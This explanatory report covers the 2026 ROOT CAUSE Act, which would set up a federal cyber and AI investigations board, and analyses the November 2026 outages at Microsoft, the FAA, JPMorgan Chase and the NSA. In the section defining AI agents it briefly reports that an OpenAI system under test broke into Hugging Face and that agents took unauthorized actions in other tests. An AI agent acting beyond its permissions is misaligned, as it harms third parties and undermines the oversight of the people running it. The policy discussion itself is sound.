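# The 2026 US bill for a national cyber and AI investigations board

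## The November 2026 bill and what it proposes

The ROOT CAUSE Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would create a federal board to investigate cyber and artificial intelligence (AI) incidents. Rep. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, introduced it on November 17, 2026, with Rep. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. The board, named the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, would operate within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps government and industry defend their computer networks.

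The bill followed a run of outages. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, counted failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency within six days, none of which officials have tied to hackers. On November 18 the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House hearing that the outages were separate and linked to maintenance and technical changes, according to Gooding (2026), in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*. The link to AI is less direct. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, connects the outages with the wider problem that AI keeps finding serious software flaws in ageing systems that businesses will struggle to upgrade.

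No federal agency has published an account that examines the November failures together. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed major cyber incidents from 2022, has had no members since January 2025. Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, contrasted this with aviation in an interview with Hanson. After a plane crash, investigators look for the root cause and share what they learn, and standards change as a result. Zabierek said software "has no standing equivalent."

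Torres has wanted such a body for some time. After a defective update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world in July 2024, he announced a plan to write the Cyber Safety Review Board into law so that a later administration could not simply let it lapse. The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown* quotes him asking for an "automatic process" of federal investigation after any cyber event, "be it an attack or an accident." Luttrell has worked across party lines on CISA before. His office's *Luttrell, Turner Introduce DHS Cybersecurity On-The-Job Training Program Act* (2025) describes a bill he wrote with the Texas Democrat Sylvester Turner, under which CISA would train Homeland Security employees from other fields for cybersecurity work.

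### What the bill would do

The best evidence of the bill's contents is its official title, from which Hanson quotes. Press reports support four provisions:

- The bill would create the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA.
- The board would "determine root causes" of incidents.
- It would also "develop recommendations to prevent similar incidents."
- Reviews would become a legal requirement, according to Robert Silvers, a former chair of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who told Hanson that the bill would "mandate these reviews by law."

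All four are known only from press reports, not from the bill's text. The fourth, a duty to review, rests on one supporter's description and is the vaguest. It could mean that certain incidents automatically trigger an investigation, as Torres wanted in 2024, or only that a board must exist and review some incidents.

The list does not say who would appoint the members, which incidents would qualify, how much money the board would have, or whether it could force a company to hand over records. These details would largely determine how strong the board is. Having "investigations" in its name instead of "review" would not give it more power than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which depended on companies' cooperation because it had no subpoena power, the legal authority to order people to produce documents or testify.

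In September 2026 Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar but separate proposal for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, says it would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. Markey's board would be independent and have subpoena power, whereas Luttrell and Torres would put theirs inside an existing agency. Hanson mentions subpoena power only for Markey's board, which weakly suggests that the board in the House bill would lack it.

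Hanson reports that the House bill has gone to committee but does not name the committee. This is most likely the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA's parent department and held the November 18 hearing. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Proposals made alongside it

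According to the summary at the head of *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), lawmakers are "also proposing" safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies and stronger coordination between CISA and technology providers. The wording leaves unclear whether these two ideas are part of the ROOT CAUSE Act or belong to other proposals.

The board, the safeguards for AI agents and the coordination with CISA are probably separate proposals. The words quoted from the official title mention only the board, and lawmakers had already put forward the other two ideas elsewhere. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, addresses agents. Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) dates its introduction to September 9, more than two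 months before the ROOT CAUSE Act. On coordination, House members wrote to the National Cyber Director, a White House official, on May 13 to ask for a joint plan between government and industry to handle the large number of software flaws that AI systems are now finding (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Neither document proves that the proposals are separate, because lawmakers often fold one proposal into another, and official titles in Congress commonly end with the catch-all "and for other purposes." Until the bill's text settles the question, it is safer to assume that each of the three could pass or fail independently.

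In the November coverage, Gottheimer also calls for requiring the government to review powerful AI models before their developers release them. The date and setting of his November call are unclear. Hanson names only Luttrell and Torres as sponsors of the ROOT CAUSE Act. On the evidence so far, Gottheimer is not a cosponsor, though he has commented on the debate around the bill and wrote a separate bill on agents.

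Gottheimer took this position months before the bill. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release (Hecht, Barron and Teo, *AI*, 2026). Gottheimer said the same day that the order was a step in the right direction but that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He co-chairs the House Commission on AI and is the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that covers the National Security Agency and cyber matters.

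### The agencies and the terms

Two agencies with different roles recur in all these proposals. CISA handles operations: it warns of threats, helps organizations respond to attacks, and can order federal civilian agencies to fix dangerous flaws in their systems. It mostly advises private companies and exchanges information with them, even though they own much of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks.

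The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes standards and technical guidance. Private companies are generally free to ignore its cybersecurity guidance, though many follow it because customers or insurers expect them to or government contracts call for it. NIST also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of known software flaws. Organizations across the world use the database, the Office of Rep. Ross notes. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a House draft from June 2026 would give NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent basis in law and have it certify outside auditors of AI companies.

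The Stop Rogue AI Act shows how NIST and CISA might share a job. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for using AI agents securely. CISA would help ensure that federal civilian agencies apply them. The standards would be voluntary for most private organizations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

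An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, but an agent with access to the mail account can send it without a person's approval, and may take dozens of further steps before anyone looks. The risk therefore depends on the agent's permissions as well as its capabilities. Lawmakers became much more interested in agents after an OpenAI system under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in the summer of 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) calls the attack inadvertent on OpenAI's part, and Sabin reports that agents took unauthorized actions in other tests over the same two months.

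A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained system, and an agent is usually a model with tools and permissions, so the same frontier model may power a chatbot and thousands of agents. This year's frontier model will be ordinary in a year or two, which makes it hard to write a legal threshold that a company can tell it has crossed. The June House draft avoids part of this problem by setting a threshold for the company instead of the model. Its heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which Cybersecurity Dive reports means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with a very powerful model could therefore escape those duties.

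The bill's title refers to root causes, in the plural. A root cause is an underlying condition without which an incident would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, and an incident can easily have several. According to MeriTalk, the immediate cause of the 2024 CrowdStrike failure was a defective update that the company sent to Windows systems. An investigator looking for root causes would also ask why testing passed the update, why it reached so many machines at once, and why one security product could stop a computer from starting. Each answer points to a different repair, and some of the repairs lie outside CrowdStrike.

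### How a bill becomes law

Any member of the House can introduce a bill, and thousands are introduced in each two-year Congress. Members sometimes circulate a discussion draft first to collect objections. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft, still had blanks for the bill number and committee name. Once a member introduces a bill, it gets a number and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees.

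Most bills never get past committee. The committee chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to bring the bill to a "markup", the session in which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full House. Amendments can replace almost the entire text. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, which concerns the reporting of flaws in AI systems, replaces everything after the bill's opening formula. The ROOT CAUSE Act is still at the introduction stage, so its provisions could also change.

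If the committee approves a bill, the House has to pass it, and then the Senate has to pass the same text. If the two chambers pass different versions, they must resolve the differences and vote again. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A small bill can take a shorter route if it is added to a large one that Congress is almost certain to pass, such as the annual defense bill.

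Even if the bill becomes law, the board may not be able to start work, because Congress authorizes a body in one law and usually funds it in another. Without a budget, the board would accomplish little. Zabierek mentioned both steps to Hanson, hoping that Congress would authorize a review board and "appropriate funding for it."

The current Congress ends soon, so the bill will probably have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a reintroduced bill would go to committees with new chairs. Silvers told Hanson that many people in cybersecurity hope the new Congress will take up the matter.

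### The jobs the proposals set

Whatever happens to the particular bills, somebody would have to do the work they describe. It comes to seven jobs:

1. **Founding the board.** Congress has to give it a legal basis and a budget, and decide who appoints its members and how far they can act without permission from the agency that houses them.
2. **Choosing incidents.** There are far more failures than any board could investigate, and the rule for picking them determines whether accidents get the same attention as attacks.
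3. **Obtaining evidence.** The logs and internal messages that explain a failure mostly belong to the company that suffered it, whose lawyers may not want to share them.
4. **Finding causes.** Investigators have to get from the event that set off an incident to the conditions behind it, and then persuade somebody to act on the recommendations.
5. **Controlling agents.** Federal agencies need to know which AI agents are running on their networks, what each one may do and what it has done.
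6. **Coordinating fixes.** CISA and technology providers have to get repairs into working systems before attackers exploit the flaws, without causing new outages on the way.
7. **Reviewing models.** If the government is to test frontier models before release, it needs qualified testers, access to the models and a rule for what happens when a model fails.

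## What failed in the November 2026 outages

The outages that preceded the ROOT CAUSE Act began at Microsoft on Thursday, November 12, 2026, and reached the National Security Agency (NSA) on Tuesday, November 17, the day Luttrell and Torres introduced the bill. Between those dates, systems also failed at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, and JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank. Outsiders could see most of the effects, but the public depends almost entirely on the organizations that failed and their suppliers to explain the causes. Microsoft has published two reports, while JPMorgan Chase and the NSA have offered only a few sentences each. The parties to the FAA failure have contradicted each other in public.

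### Microsoft, November 12 and 13

Users first found that they could not connect to their mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The trouble then spread to Teams, file storage, the Copilot assistant and security products such as Defender. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the outage reached 74 countries. The disruption lasted most of a day. Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote on X that it was "not a cyberattack or an issue caused by AI tooling."

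The failure happened in the gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on to the servers that hold the mailboxes. A fix that Microsoft rolled out to the gateways in July introduced a defect that did no visible harm for about four months. Microsoft says in its *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, that the defect was in a Windows configuration that Exchange Online uses, and not in standard Windows installations. An affected server stopped responding when its load rose far enough.

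Three conditions raised the load on November 12. Part of the gateway capacity was offline for planned maintenance; Microsoft had put the share at nearly 14 percent in its preliminary report. Teams traffic had moved onto the Exchange Online gateways. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) calls this a failover, in which one set of servers takes over the work of another. North American traffic was also at its peak. Microsoft says its servers would normally have coped with all three conditions at once.

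A hypothetical example shows how the combination could do so much damage. Only the 14 percent and 80 percent figures come from Microsoft. Suppose 100 identical gateway servers run at 60 percent of capacity on an ordinary day. If one unit of traffic is the full capacity of one server, total traffic is 60 units. Peak demand adds 6 units, and the Teams traffic adds another 6. A sound server can run at up to 100 percent of capacity, but a server with the defect hangs above 80 percent. The load on each server is the total traffic divided by the number of servers still working.

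| Situation (illustration) | Servers working | Traffic | Load per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Maintenance only | 86 | 60 | 70% |
| Maintenance and peak demand | 86 | 66 | 77% |
| Peak demand and Teams traffic | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| All three conditions | 86 | 72 | 84% |
| All three, after 10 servers hang | 76 | 72 | 95% |
| All three, after 69 servers hang | 17 | 72 | 424% |

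In this example, the servers can handle any two of the conditions, but all three together push the load to 84 percent, which is too much for a server with the defect, though a sound one could carry it. Microsoft says that its service automatically redistributed traffic when capacity became unavailable. That normally hides the loss of a server from users, but here each server that hung passed its load to the rest and pushed them further past the limit. Once 14 have hung, the other 72 are at 100 percent, and losing another would overload even servers without the defect. At the worst moment of the real outage, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. In the example, that leaves 17 servers with over four times the traffic they can carry.

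Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, adds a failed containment system to the causes. Engineers often contain an overload by turning some users away so that the rest still get service. With the numbers above, refusing one request in twenty at the start would have brought the load just under 80 percent, and no server would have hung. Recovery may have been slow partly because a server that restarts with that much traffic waiting will hang again unless engineers hold the traffic back.

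Microsoft had tested its servers under heavy load. It says that the tests missed the defect partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware. A weak machine runs short of processing power or memory early, which ends the test. If the defect appears only at traffic levels that require a stronger machine, tests on weak machines will miss it. This is an inference from a brief explanation, and "partly" implies that the tests had other gaps too.

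Microsoft's account is the most complete of the four, and it is fairly credible because the company blames its own fix and testing. But outsiders cannot check the traffic figures or the state of the servers without Microsoft's records.

### The national ground stop, November 13

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern on Friday, November 13, the FAA's network became unstable at 17 of its 22 en route centers, where controllers guide aircraft between airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, an order that holds departing flights on the ground. The FAA says in its question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, that it acted "out of an abundance of caution." Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

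PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) counts the November ground stop as the second national one since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The first was in January 2023, after the failure of a different FAA system, which sends notices to pilots. The November stop was the longest since 2001.

The FAA reports that operators canceled about 12,462 flights, but cautions that the stop did not directly cause all of them. Airlines cancel some flights every day because of weather or mechanical trouble. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, gives nearly 10,000 cancellations. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) gives more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. The flight total probably includes delays.

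The trouble began during an upgrade of the FAA's telecommunications network, which the contractor L3Harris has been moving from copper lines to optical fiber. L3Harris says more than 70 percent of the work is done. On November 13, the company was installing a new router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports the FAA's early findings that two sites, El Dorado and a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas, flooded the network with roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That rate, 200 to 250 a second, is modest for modern equipment, but the FAA says it destabilized its aging machines.

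The strongest evidence about the trigger is that the network settled once L3Harris blocked both sites suspected of being the source. The FAA, which says the flooding began on Juniper routers, then disabled the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones.

The cause of the flood, and the reason it took hours to stop, have been disputed ever since. On the first night, unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Officials pointed to old infrastructure (CBS News, *Travelers stranded and thousands of flights canceled after FAA ground stop*, 2026). The next day Duffy blamed either "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment." By November 15 the FAA and L3Harris were testing the routers with help from the FBI and the networking companies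 Juniper and Cisco (Kite, *FAA ground stop*, 2026).

On November 30, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said a recent change from copper to fiber on one circuit had made worse. The incompatibility set off a "flooding" of messages that overwhelmed the network. The company has asked a router manufacturer, which it does not name, for a software change as a lasting fix.

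Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, disputes the implication that its product was at fault. The device converts signals from old-style circuits into the packets that modern networks carry. HPE told Burke that it performed "exactly as it was configured and did not fail." HPE also said it does not make the router that L3Harris wants new software for.

Federal officials have since moved closer to HPE's position. On December 1, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House panel that the cause was a bad installation of a new router on a flawed fiber line (Inquisitr, *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop*, 2026). He said he was surprised that work at one remote site could set off a flood across the whole network. He also testified that the contractor was trying to fix a network problem when it triggered the stop (Chappell, *FAA head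 details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on December 2 that L3Harris had configured the El Dorado router wrongly, which created "a loop of data," and that monitoring of the network was inadequate. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that he also admitted the department's oversight of its contractors was "not to the level we should have."

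These accounts overlap. Two routers can be incompatible because someone configured one of them wrongly, and a damaged line can expose the mismatch. Poor monitoring would then explain why the outage lasted so long better than why it started. The parties mainly disagree about whether L3Harris set up the equipment incorrectly or installed it properly and encountered a flaw that nobody could have expected. Duffy and HPE both blame the configuration, but both have an interest in doing so. HPE is defending its product, and Duffy is defending his department while asking Congress for $50 billion to rebuild air traffic control. L3Harris also has a contract and a reputation to protect.

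A earlier failure counts somewhat against the contractor. In 2009 an FAA network failure delayed 820 flights, and the Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris. The danger that one misconfigured router posed to this network was therefore known 17 years before the 2026 outages, though this does not show what happened in El Dorado.

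The department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. In a memo, Duffy cited possible problems with pre-deployment testing, installation, monitoring and incident response, along with potential misrepresentations by the company. L3Harris says it welcomes the investigation and will cooperate. It denies Duffy's claim that it failed to hand over network test logs after the stop.

An inspector general is more independent than any of the parties, but the request concerns the contractor's performance, so the investigation could leave out the FAA's own choices. The technical question was also still open at the start of December. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which a person familiar with the inquiry said there was no final determination.

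### JPMorgan Chase, November 16

On Monday, November 16, a failure at JPMorgan Chase led thousands of people to report trouble reaching their accounts at several large US banks and using Zelle, a service for sending money between bank customers. Joe Evangelisti, a spokesman for JPMorgan Chase, blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system," meaning equipment at the bank's own sites rather than a rented cloud service, and said the problem was "not cyber-related."

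*A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) includes statements from other companies that support this account of the scope. U.S. Bank said its systems were not directly affected but customers might see delays in Zelle payments involving other institutions. Zelle's operator said its network was fully operational. Bank of America and Citigroup customers had difficulty mainly when they tried to exchange money with Chase customers.

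Evangelisti called it "not a systemic issue," because it affected other banks only when they were party to a transaction with Chase. That accurately describes where the bug was, but Chase, the largest bank, is party to so many transactions that a fault in its equipment can delay payments for people who have never held an account there.

Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions* reports that the bank confirmed transactions were back to normal by Monday evening. It also says that customers had access to their accounts and funds throughout, which seems to conflict with the thousands of complaints about online access. Perhaps customers could still get their money by card or at branches while the website and app were down.

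The bank's description of the cause leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know, including which hardware was involved, whether the bug was new, and what triggered it that Monday.

### The National Security Agency, November 17

The fourth failure was at the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. In a three-sentence statement on Tuesday, November 17, the NSA said that it had "experienced temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance." It said that some internal systems were affected but that its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational.

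A defense official told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the problem disrupted NSANet, the internal network on which National Security Agency employees share classified information (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). CNN described the network as down, whereas The Record reported intermittent service, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Reports Internal Systems Degraded During Scheduled Maintenance* (2026). The agency did not name the network or confirm when it had fully restored service.

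The phrase "routine maintenance" indicates when the failure happened but very little about why. Maintenance on an important network should not take it down, and the agency says it builds in layers of redundancy to keep operations going during such work. Either the redundancy partly failed or the maintenance affected something that had no backup. The NSA has good reasons to keep the details of a classified network secret, so the public is less likely to learn the cause in this case than in the other three.

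### What officials told Congress

By then other companies were having trouble too. An internal outage at United Airlines delayed departures on Monday, and on Tuesday Apple acknowledged that its App Store and other services had failed after an internal update. The failures led to suspicion of hostile involvement. On Tuesday, before the hearing, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who is also the president's national security adviser, said that there was "zero evidence" of this and that the failures had different causes.

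On Wednesday, November 18, Clayton appeared before the House with Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and the FBI's deputy director, as a photograph published with Geller's article shows. Hanson reports that Clayton called the outages separate and told members that the administration did not believe they were a coordinated cyberattack.

That was an early judgment, made while the FAA was still looking for the root cause of its outage and two days before Microsoft's fuller report. Officials said that week that the failures were not coordinated and that none of them was an attack, which are two different claims.

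The evidence since then has mostly strengthened their case. The Microsoft and FAA outages now have detailed explanations based on ordinary technical faults. The companies fighting over blame for the ground stop have not suggested that a hacker was involved, though L3Harris in particular would have a strong motive to say so if it had any sign of one. For JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, the public has only their word and the administration's, but no evidence contradicts them.

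### Whether a rush to patch was behind it

Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, offered an explanation for the timing of the outages that does not require an attack. He said AI is finding software flaws across huge numbers of systems, so companies and agencies are under pressure to patch the flaws immediately and often all at once. Systems that were not built for that pace of change then break.

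Clayton had given a similar explanation on CNBC on November 17, but spoke of organizations patching and upgrading old systems in general, and the published remarks do not mention AI. Warner's version explains a particular outage only if somebody was rushing to apply a security patch and that work caused the failure or made it worse. The stated causes of the outages fit this explanation to different degrees.

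The Microsoft outage gives Warner's claim some support, because a fix introduced the defect. But Microsoft rolled out that fix in July and the servers failed in November, so a burst of patching in the week of the outage would not explain the defect. It is unclear whether the July fix closed a security hole, or whether the planned maintenance that took capacity offline included urgent patches. If either is true, Warner would be partly right. Lamanna's statement that AI tooling did not cause the outage does not settle this, because Warner's claim is about flaws that AI finds, and an engineer can fix such a flaw without using AI.

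**The FAA outage** is a poor fit for an explanation based on newly discovered security flaws, because none of the competing accounts involves one. L3Harris was replacing copper lines that it calls "increasingly unsupportable," as part of a program already more than 70 percent complete. Clayton's broader explanation, that old systems fail while people are upgrading them, fits this case well.

JPMorgan Chase cannot be tested. A hurried patch the weekend before might have introduced a software bug, or the bug might have been in the equipment for years.

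The NSA's maintenance could have included emergency patching, since administrators often install patches during scheduled maintenance. But the agency called the work routine, which would be an unlikely description of an emergency. Only its maintenance records would show whether the work was routine or an emergency.

The public record does not confirm Warner's explanation for any of the four outages, and his explanation is probably wrong for the one that disrupted travel most. Warner allowed for this, saying that "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents." He could still be right about the wider pressure on computer systems, which Geller's reporting also describes, even if that pressure did not cause these outages.

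Clayton's version is easier to defend, but it explains less. Systems tend to break while people are changing them, and organizations are always upgrading something, even in quiet weeks. Attributing this cluster to the pace of upgrades would require evidence that unusually many changes were under way in mid-November, and Clayton gave no figures.

The remaining possibility is that four separate organizations had failures in the same six days by coincidence. Press attention can also make a cluster look tighter than it is. After the Microsoft outage and the ground stop, reporters had reason to look for more failures, and a short disruption at the NSA or in Apple's App Store might have received little notice in another month. The ground stop would have made news at any time, because such an event has happened only twice in 25 years, but its rarity is not evidence either way about whether it was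 connected to the other failures.

Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter for the *New York Times*, wrote on November 17 that what she was hearing did not contradict the official line that most of the failures came from "screwy updates." She still wanted "far more analysis of why so much is breaking at once." The records that could explain this are fairly ordinary. They would show what Microsoft's July fix was for, what JPMorgan Chase had changed before that Monday, and what the NSA's staff were installing when the network went down. The organizations hold these records themselves. A federal board's legal powers would determine whether it could have demanded them, or investigated accidents like these at all.

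## Setting up the board: law, members and independence

When the November outages began, the federal government already had a board for reviewing major cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it had no members. Its history is the best available guide for Congress in deciding how firmly to establish a new board in law, whether to house it inside CISA, who should serve, whether members may hold other jobs, and where the money should come from.

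### How the old board began and ended

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, in Executive Order 14028. He was responding to SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign in which hackers got into federal agencies and companies by tampering with updates to widely used network software. The first members took their seats in February 2022.

Trey Herr, who then led cybersecurity policy work at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described the board's membership to the Senate in *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (Herr, 2024). He said seven federal bodies supplied one member each: the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Another seven members came from companies such as Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon. Robert Silvers chaired the board while he was under secretary for policy at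 the Department of Homeland Security.

CISA managed and funded the board. When the members finished a report, CISA's director gave it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who passed it to the president and then released a version without classified or private information.

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including those on the board. The board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers backed by the Chinese government broke into American telephone companies. Huffman wrote that future committee work would focus "solely on advancing our critical mission to protect the homeland."

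The president stopped the board's Salt Typhoon review by removing its members, and the seats have now been empty for almost two years. He did not have to abolish the board, although ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* describes him as having done so to cut costs and return the department's attention to national security.

Four Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, later wrote to Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, asking her to restore the board. They argued that it fit the administration's own wish to draw on private expertise. According to ExecutiveGov, they also warned that the dismissals and the doubt about the board's future were weakening defenses in both companies and government.

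### A law or an executive order

An executive order can set up a board quickly and without a vote in Congress. Biden's order produced a working board in just under nine months. But only an act of Congress can give a board subpoena power or shield cooperating companies from lawsuits, and any later president can revoke an executive order.

In April 2023, well before the dismissals, the Department of Homeland Security sent Congress its draft, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have written the board into the Homeland Security Act. Congress passed neither that draft nor the bill that Torres announced after the CrowdStrike failure.

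The ROOT CAUSE Act could easily resemble the 2023 draft, so it matters whether that draft would have saved the board in January 2025. Under the draft, the secretary "shall establish" the board and appoint up to 20 members. At least seven would have to be federal officials, one from each of the bodies that Herr lists. The numbers of officials and outsiders could not differ by more than one, so the board would also need at least six outsiders. The smallest lawful board would therefore have 13 members, and a secretary who left every seat empty would have been breaking the law.

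But the draft set no deadline for filling seats, and it is unclear who could have sued to force the secretary to act. It also did not restrict dismissals. Unless a law provides otherwise, US courts generally let the official who appoints someone to a federal post remove them. Huffman could therefore have dismissed every outside member on the same day, and the department could have chosen replacements it preferred or delayed replacing them.

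A stronger law would also limit the reasons for removing board members. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, serve fixed terms, and by statute the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in 2025 Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, despite this limit, and his administration has argued in court that the Constitution allows a president to dismiss members of such bodies at will.

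Another case from January 2025 is closer to what Congress is now considering. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks counterterrorism programs for abuses, is a statutory body with five Senate-confirmed seats, of which one party can hold at most three. A week after the Huffman memo, Trump removed the board's three Democrats. That left one member, too few for the board to carry out most of its official business.

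So a statute makes a board harder to abolish, but does not guarantee that it will have members. An administration that wanted the board gone would have to publicly ignore a legal duty or persuade Congress to repeal it, whereas in January 2025 a memo about advisory committees was enough to disband the earlier board.

### Inside CISA or on its own

Luttrell and Torres would put the board in CISA, and there are good practical reasons for that. CISA already has offices, lawyers, secure computers, staff with security clearances, and working relationships with many of the companies whose systems fail. A new agency would have to set all of this up before it could open its first investigation.

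The main objection is that a board in CISA would sometimes have to investigate CISA itself. To review an incident seriously, investigators will often have to ask whether the agency's warnings came in time or its advice was any good. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, can also be the victim. Nextgov/FCW reported that in October 2026 a hacktivist group calling itself the Department of Peace claimed to have obtained the department's records, and that a leak exposed employees' contact details. If the current secretary, Markwayne Mullin, appointed the board's members, they would be judging his department.

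The old board may have felt this pressure. It never reviewed SolarWinds, even though that incident led to its creation and Biden's order had asked for a review. Herr offers two explanations, which he calls speculative. A review might have made the government's own security look bad, or the board might have thought a review was pointless without the power to compel evidence. Only the first explanation concerns the board's place in government, and no public evidence favors either one.

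Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation. When it created the NTSB in 1967, it tied the board administratively to the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Investigators often had to ask whether the FAA's rules or its air traffic controllers had contributed to a crash. In 1974 Congress separated the board from the department entirely. Herr told senators that arguments over the size, membership and independence of the country's air crash investigation bodies had by then lasted about 50 years, and that cyber investigators should expect similar ones.

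The comparison slightly overstates CISA's conflict, because the FAA regulates airlines while CISA mostly advises companies. But CISA does some regulatory work. In 2024 it was writing the rules under which operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents, so a company that gives CISA's board an embarrassing log may wonder whether CISA's regulators will see it.

Markey's board would avoid the problem by not belonging to any department. Johnson reports that it would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, operate separately from regulatory review and enforcement, and not assign legal fault. It would also have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts.

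A board inside an agency can still have considerable freedom if the law grants it. The most important freedom is probably the right to publish. Under the 2023 draft, the board's chair would send each report to the secretary, who would share the report "or portions thereof" with the public. A secretary could use that phrase to protect real secrets or to withhold an embarrassing chapter, and readers would have trouble telling which. If the ROOT CAUSE Act lets the board publish its findings without CISA's approval, removing only classified and confidential material, the board's location will matter much less.

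### Part-time experts or full-time investigators

The fullest public debate on the old board's design took place at a hearing on January 17, 2024. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published the transcript as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company for small businesses, wanted Congress to fund an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators. She said the existing members were respected but had other jobs, and so lacked the "time, freedom, or authority" for thorough investigations.

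She asked senators to imagine an NTSB run the same way, with the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer investigating crashes. In her view, this structure was why the first two reports had simple conclusions that everybody could accept. She compared these conclusions to finding that a plane crashed because the pilot flew it into the ground, and advising pilots not to do that again.

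A simple calculation supports her point about time. If 14 part-time members each gave the board one day a week, they would together work 14 days a week, slightly less than three full-time investigators. Busy executives and senior officials may well give less, and they have to find hours when all of them are free. Staff can do much of the work between meetings, but if they are on loan from CISA, the board again depends on its host.

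Making members full-time has drawbacks too. People who understand how a large cloud service works can earn far more by running one than by investigating one for the government, and their knowledge starts to go out of date after a few years away. The NTSB faces the same difficulty with aircraft, but aircraft designs change more slowly.

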